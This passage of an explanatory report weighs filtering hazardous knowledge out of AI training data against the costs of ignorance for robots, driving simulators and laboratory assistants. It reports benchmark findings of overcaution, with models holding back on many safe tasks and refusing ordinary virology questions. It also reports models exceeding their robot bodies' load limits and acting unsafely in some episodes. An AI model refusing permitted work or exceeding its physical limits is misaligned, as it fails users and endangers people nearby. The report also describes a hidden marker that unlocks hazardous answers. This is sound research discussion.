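Their example of a defence at the data stage is ReSim, a driving simulator. Recordings of careful drivers taught it too little about dangerous manoeuvres, so its developers added recordings of bad driving from another simulator, which is the reverse of withholding data. Their example at the memory stage is RePo, which trains a latent model to discard details that don't help it predict rewards or future states, such as a distracting background. That is closer to what Bariach wants, but RePo would tend to keep information about a hazard because hazards affect what happens next.

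### Official guidance on training data

AI safety experts have asked for shared filters to keep material relevant to biological and chemical weapons out of training data. They consider filtering especially important for models with public weights, because it is currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. That advice could apply to Cosmos or V-JEPA 2 as well as to language models.

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety chapter for the most capable models, which treats help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as a systemic risk. The chapter lists data filtering as one example of a safety measure, along with others such as output filters and staged access, so a developer can follow the code without withholding any knowledge from its models.

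The code's documentation form also covers how developers detect unsuitable data, such as illegal content, child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent and personal data. Developers provide this information to the EU's AI Office on request and don't have to publish it, so regulators may learn more about a model's data than the public does.

Whether the code applies to a world model depends partly on what the model produces. In its guidelines, the European Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The stricter safety duties normally start at 10²⁵ operations. Genie 4 generates speech and turns text into video, so it would probably count if its training used enough operations. V-JEPA 2 predicts abstract representations, so it probably wouldn't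 count by that test, regardless of what it had learned about how objects break.

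## The costs of ignorance for robots, vehicles and legitimate users

A robot that doesn't know boiling tea can shatter a cold glass is harder to misuse for that purpose, but it will also break more glasses by accident. An agent needs some hazardous knowledge to protect the people around it, and engineers, doctors and safety testers need it for their work. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a robot model that watches a video of a child near an electrical outlet and identifies the danger of a shock. A model that had learned nothing about electric shocks might miss that danger.

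### How well embodied agents recognise hazards

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests measure whether the models that control robots understand physical danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* introduced the first version in March 2025, along with written rules for robots and automatic ways of improving those rules. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) based the second version on reports of injuries treated in about 100 US emergency departments. In one case, a three-year-old had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to predict the most likely injury and its severity, then assess whether a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother, would reduce the risk.

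The best models of September 2025 were good at recognising dangers described in text. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in 92.3 percent of the text scenarios on average. They were worse at judging actions, where the top score was 74 percent, and at recognising dangers on video. The gap between text and video was 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 percent for GPT-5. In another task, the researchers told each model the limits of its robot body, such as a maximum load of 10 kilograms per arm, and asked it to point to objects it could safely handle. Every model broke the limits in at least 38.6 percent of cases.

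These models had learned more about danger from text than they could apply to what they saw. Deleting accident footage from the training video would probably widen that gap, because a robot would have fewer examples connecting written warnings to the sight of a hazard.

Newer versions of the test deal with robots that carry out long tasks. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe commands to the software that moves the robot, judges correctly whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), it also covers decisions to stop or continue. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the company's new planning model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work only once the area was clear. They call it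 the company's safest model, but the company ran the tests itself.

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed scores for current models from several companies. It has 1,092 tasks based on single images and 540 based on image sequences. For each task, the model has to choose a type of response, such as going ahead, refusing, asking a question, going ahead with precautions or handing over to a person. It also has to name the hazard and propose a workable next action. An answer counts as complete only if every part is right.

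Claude Opus 5.5 gave complete answers to 56.1 percent of the single-image tasks and 61.5 percent of the sequences. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8 and 57.2 percent. Ignorance of hazards does not seem to be the main reason for these low scores. When Claude Opus 5.5 chose the right type of response to a single image, it also named the hazard correctly about 96 percent of the time, but it got the handling wrong in about a fifth of those cases. It went ahead in only 4.6 percent of the single-image tasks that called for an intervention, but it also held back in 49.2 percent of those that were safe to carry out, which would frustrate the owner of a household robot.

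A robot can also know about a danger and still move unsafely, for example by knocking over a glass it knows is fragile. Restoring every deleted accident video would not fix such a robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that robot policies completed more than 90 percent of their tabletop tasks but did something unsafe in 18 to 28 percent of episodes. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark with 13 safety categories, also found that policies often completed tasks unsafely.

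The video tests depend on knowledge that a filter might remove. Cui and colleagues point out that dangerous events are rare in robot recordings and unsafe to stage, so they made their scenes with a video generator, as Jindal and colleagues did. If the makers of video generators deleted footage of accidents, such tests would be harder to build. Developers also use world models to look for unsafe behaviour before a robot acts, and they would miss any accident that the model can't simulate.

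### Models before and after hazard training

The fairest way to measure the harm from ignorance would be to train two models on the same data, except with the hazardous material removed for one of them, and put each in charge of a robot. These benchmarks instead compare finished models, which differ in many other ways. Cui and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison by fine-tuning two small open models, with about 2 and 4 billion parameters, on 40,000 examples of safe and unsafe situations. In the table, "missed" is the percentage of tasks needing an intervention in which the model went ahead anyway, and "needless" is the percentage of safe tasks in which it did anything other than go ahead.

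| Model | Single images: complete | Missed | Needless | Sequences: complete | Missed | Needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, before | 20.8 | 46.0 | 22.3 | 7.6 | 75.0 | 10.5 |
| 2 billion, after | 44.6 | 5.1 | 29.5 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 71.9 |
| 4 billion, before | 37.3 | 64.7 | 1.9 | 13.1 | 23.2 | 47.4 |
| 4 billion, after | 52.2 | 7.0 | 17.4 | 27.4 | 0.0 | 71.9 |

Before this training, the larger model went ahead in almost two thirds of the single-image tasks that needed an intervention, compared with 7 percent afterwards. On sequences, both models no longer missed any hazards, but they held back in 71.9 percent of the safe tasks. They also called for human help more often after failures they could have fixed themselves.

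The models had already been trained on a great deal of text and many images, so they did not start out ignorant. The new examples also taught them to use the test's response types, which would have raised their scores even if they had learned nothing new about danger. The experiment therefore shows that training on hazards can make a small model much less reckless, but not how reckless a filtered model would be.

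### Why Waymo wants a simulator that has seen tornadoes

Developers of self-driving vehicles have a practical reason to want broad training data. In February 2026, Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced a driving simulator built on Genie 3. Its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles on public roads without a human driver, but even that much driving includes few disasters. Waymo says that most driving simulators learn only from a company's own road recordings. Because Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied set of videos, the new simulator can generate scenes that Waymo's cars never recorded. The company's examples include a tornado, a flooded street with furniture floating in it, a fire, and an elephant.

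Waymo trained Genie 3 further to also produce lidar data, the distance measurements that its cars make with lasers. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, or replay a real drive with a different action to see what would have happened. The company expects the simulator to help it expand to more markets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). If Google DeepMind had removed disasters from Genie 3's training data, Waymo would have lost the disaster scenes it was advertising.

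It is less clear how much these scenes improve safety. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The rarest scenes are also hard to check for accuracy because Waymo has no recordings of its own to compare them with. A video model can convincingly show the wrong outcome, as Kang and colleagues found with simple moving balls.

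A rough simulation is good enough for some purposes. A car that meets a tornado only has to recognise it and get away, so the exact path of the debris hardly matters. Floods need to be simulated more accurately, because a car that gets through simulated water that would stall a real one could learn to drive into floods. Waymo therefore has a reason to want both general video of disasters and accurate physics for the ones a car might try to drive through.

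### Marking hazardous sentences instead of deleting them

*Mark, Don't Erase* argues that a language model should learn hazardous material so that it can recognise what to refuse. Its method, Token Inoculation, has two stages. In the first, three researchers at NAVER AI Lab, part of the South Korean internet company, continued training a finished model on biology papers. They placed a special marker before every sentence that scored as hazardous, 40.5 percent of the total. The score depended on whether a sentence's wording was closer to that of sentences about manipulation or sentences about clinical care.

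They then fine-tuned the model on 2,000 hazardous questions. It learned to answer them when the marker was present and, for 500 of them, to refuse when the marker was absent. The company running the model never supplies the marker to the public, so users should get the refusal. The model refused slightly more often when someone typed the marker into a question.

The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions that a model with 14 billion parameters answered correctly in *Mark, Don't Erase*. The retained subjects are biology, virology and a range of subjects outside science.

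| Method | Hazardous biology | Retained subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9 | 47.9 |
| Best unlearning method | 22.9 | 72.7 |

Guessing would score 25 percent, so the low scores on hazardous biology come partly from refusals, which count as wrong. Token Inoculation has a large advantage over refusal training alone, most clearly in virology, where many harmless questions resemble dangerous ones. Of 166 ordinary virology questions, the model with refusal training alone refused 97 and the model with Token Inoculation refused 33.

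To find out why, the researchers varied the share of correct answers in the fine-tuning data from 30 to 100 percent. Models that had retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions, with a rank correlation of 0.54. They suggest that such a model can base a refusal on the answer it would give, while a model with less of this knowledge has to rely on the question's subject.

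Rathi and Radford's results seem to suggest the opposite, since their token-filtered models refused health questions more reliably than unfiltered ones. But they wanted the model to refuse a whole subject, and for that it may only need to notice that a question is unfamiliar. The NAVER researchers wanted it to refuse some virology questions and answer others, which takes more knowledge. They did not test a model trained on filtered data, so no experiment has yet tested both approaches. A household robot's problem seems closer to the one the NAVER researchers studied, because the robot has to handle knives and hot pans all day and stop only occasionally.

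The reason to delete hazardous knowledge is that someone may get hold of the model. Token Inoculation leaves the knowledge in place and is designed for models whose parameters only the provider has, so it can't be the sole protection for an open model such as Cosmos or V-JEPA 2, or for a robot that carries its model around in someone's home. Since a world model can't refuse requests, a developer could at most mark the hazards for the language model that plans the robot's actions. Marking may be the better choice if that language model runs on the company's servers, but if the buyer receives the whole system, filtering the training data at least means the buyer has to find the missing data and pay for the training.

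### Knowledge shared with medicine, chemistry and engineering

Many professionals depend on dual-use knowledge. A doctor has to know the dose at which a medicine becomes a poison. Robots can need such knowledge too. One that finds a child with a pill in his mouth has to recognize that this can be an emergency.

The virology questions in *Mark, Don't Erase* give some idea of how much safeguards reduce a model's usefulness to legitimate users. When models had to write out their answers instead of choosing from options, the original model got 34.3 percent right, compared with 29.5 percent with Token Inoculation, 24.7 percent with the best unlearning method, and 21.7 percent with refusal training alone. A virologist would lose about one correct answer in seven with Token Inoculation and more than one in three with refusal training alone. The unlearned models hardly ever refused and mostly gave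 wrong answers, and a confident wrong answer may be worse for a doctor than no answer.

In chemistry, the filtering experiments with language models have shown that aggressive filters damage knowledge of topics close to the withheld subject. Chemists need to know which reactions give off heat, both to run them and to keep them from running out of control. The loss also depends on how broad the filter is, since one aimed at a narrow class of substances would leave most of this knowledge intact.

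Engineering could lose even more, because safety calculations often start from the point of failure. If a shelf breaks at 60 kilograms, a manufacturer that wants a safety factor of three rates it for 20 kilograms. An assistant that doesn't know the breaking load can't calculate the rating, and anyone who knows the rating and the safety factor can multiply them to recover the breaking load, so a developer can't withhold one number and leave the other. This is an inference from design arithmetic and not a measured effect of any filter, but it suggests that biology, which has produced the most encouraging filtering results, is an unusually favourable case.

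Image generators have had the same problem. Stability AI strictly filtered explicit images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, and users complained that the model drew people badly. The company loosened the filter for version 2.1 the next month, explaining that the strict filter had removed many pictures of people. It said the new version drew better anatomy.

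This evidence comes from users and the company, so it is weaker than a controlled measurement. Version 2.0 also had a new component for interpreting prompts, which could have caused some of the complaints. But the company's explanation is plausible, because the strict text filter in *Deep Ignorance* also deleted much harmless material. A strict filter for fires might similarly remove a lot of footage of candles, barbecues and gas stoves.

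### Filters as tools for censors

A method that removes dangerous knowledge can also remove politically inconvenient knowledge. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) makes this objection, citing Financial Times reporting that Chinese AI companies already use keyword lists to filter "problematic" information from their data. It also cites studies in which Western models censored themselves when prompted in simplified Chinese, because the Chinese text available for training reflects the state's influence. Gaps in public data can therefore carry over into models even when their developers didn't intend them.

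Footage of a collapsed bridge or a chemical leak can embarrass a government, so even physical knowledge that seems dull can attract censors. An official who wanted the footage removed could call it hazardous, sometimes accurately.

Ball and Hackemann consider several objections to their own argument. Governments can censor AI in other ways, such as banning a model outright. Filtering is the most expensive method because it requires training a model from scratch, whereas a company can change a chatbot's hidden instructions in minutes. Courts and laws in democracies offer some protection, but only where the state can and will enforce them. Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop, because models without safeguards would make serious crimes easier. They want developers to disclose their methods and data at least to independent auditors, and they want enough competing models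 that no single company or country decides what everyone can find out.

The first two replies reduce the worry without removing it. A censor may choose the expensive method because it removes knowledge most thoroughly, and better classifiers make that method more precise. The demand for competing models also conflicts with the proposal that developers share filters for weapons material. A shared filter would save work and close gaps between companies' filters, but it would spread a mistaken or political decision to every model. Independent auditors are a reasonable compromise for hazardous knowledge, because a public list of everything a developer had removed would show readers where to look.

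### A household robot, a driving simulator and a laboratory assistant

The value of withholding knowledge depends on how many ordinary tasks use it. Suppose a household robot pours five glasses of boiling tea a day, or 1,825 a year, and one glass in 200 has just come out of the freezer. If the tea shatters 99% of these frozen glasses, a robot that knows nothing about the danger will break about nine a year. A robot that knows only that hot tea sometimes breaks glass can avoid this by warming every glass first, which takes about 30 hours a year at a minute each. A robot that knows the danger comes from cold glass can warm only the frozen ones, which takes about nine minutes a year.

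This robot should therefore know the hazards of its own kitchen quite well. It does not need to know about virology, weapons or the control of industrial plants, because nothing it does in a house depends on them. For some hazards in between, a blanket rule can replace knowledge. A robot that never mixes two cleaning products does not need to know what each mixture would do. If mixing them comes up in one task in a thousand, the rule reduces the robot's usefulness by at most 0.1 percent. The robot's maker could filter data about hazards outside the home fairly aggressively and leave in data about household accidents.

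A driving simulator covers a narrower set of actions but a much wider range of scenes. It doesn't need chemistry, and a car that can only steer, accelerate and brake will not learn any from it. It does need floods, fires and reckless drivers, because its purpose is to rehearse them. Almost no knowledge about driving can usefully be withheld, because the same predictions can be used to avoid a collision or to cause one. But a simulator built on Genie 3 starts with general knowledge from far beyond the road. A company could train on selected road video instead, but would lose the breadth it wanted. Since the simulator is an internal tool, restricting who can use it and what the car can do in it would probably sacrifice less of its usefulness than filtering its knowledge.

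A general laboratory assistant is the hardest of these systems to keep ignorant. Mixing substances might be part of half of its tasks, so the rule that barely limited the household robot would make the assistant nearly useless. By the competence theorem, an assistant that reliably achieves many different results with a reaction must have learned how that reaction behaves, including the conditions under which it gets out of control. Without that knowledge, the assistant could cause the accident the filter was meant to prevent and injure a chemist working nearby.

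An AI laboratory assistant is the system most able to fill gaps in its own knowledge, since it can read papers and run experiments. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a "capability–risk duality", in which each added ability, such as memory or tool use, also brings new vulnerabilities. A developer could still leave out a few narrow subjects that most laboratories never touch, such as enhancing dangerous viruses. For everything else, the laboratory would have to rely on checking users' identities, limiting which materials the assistant can order, and having a person approve unusual experiments.
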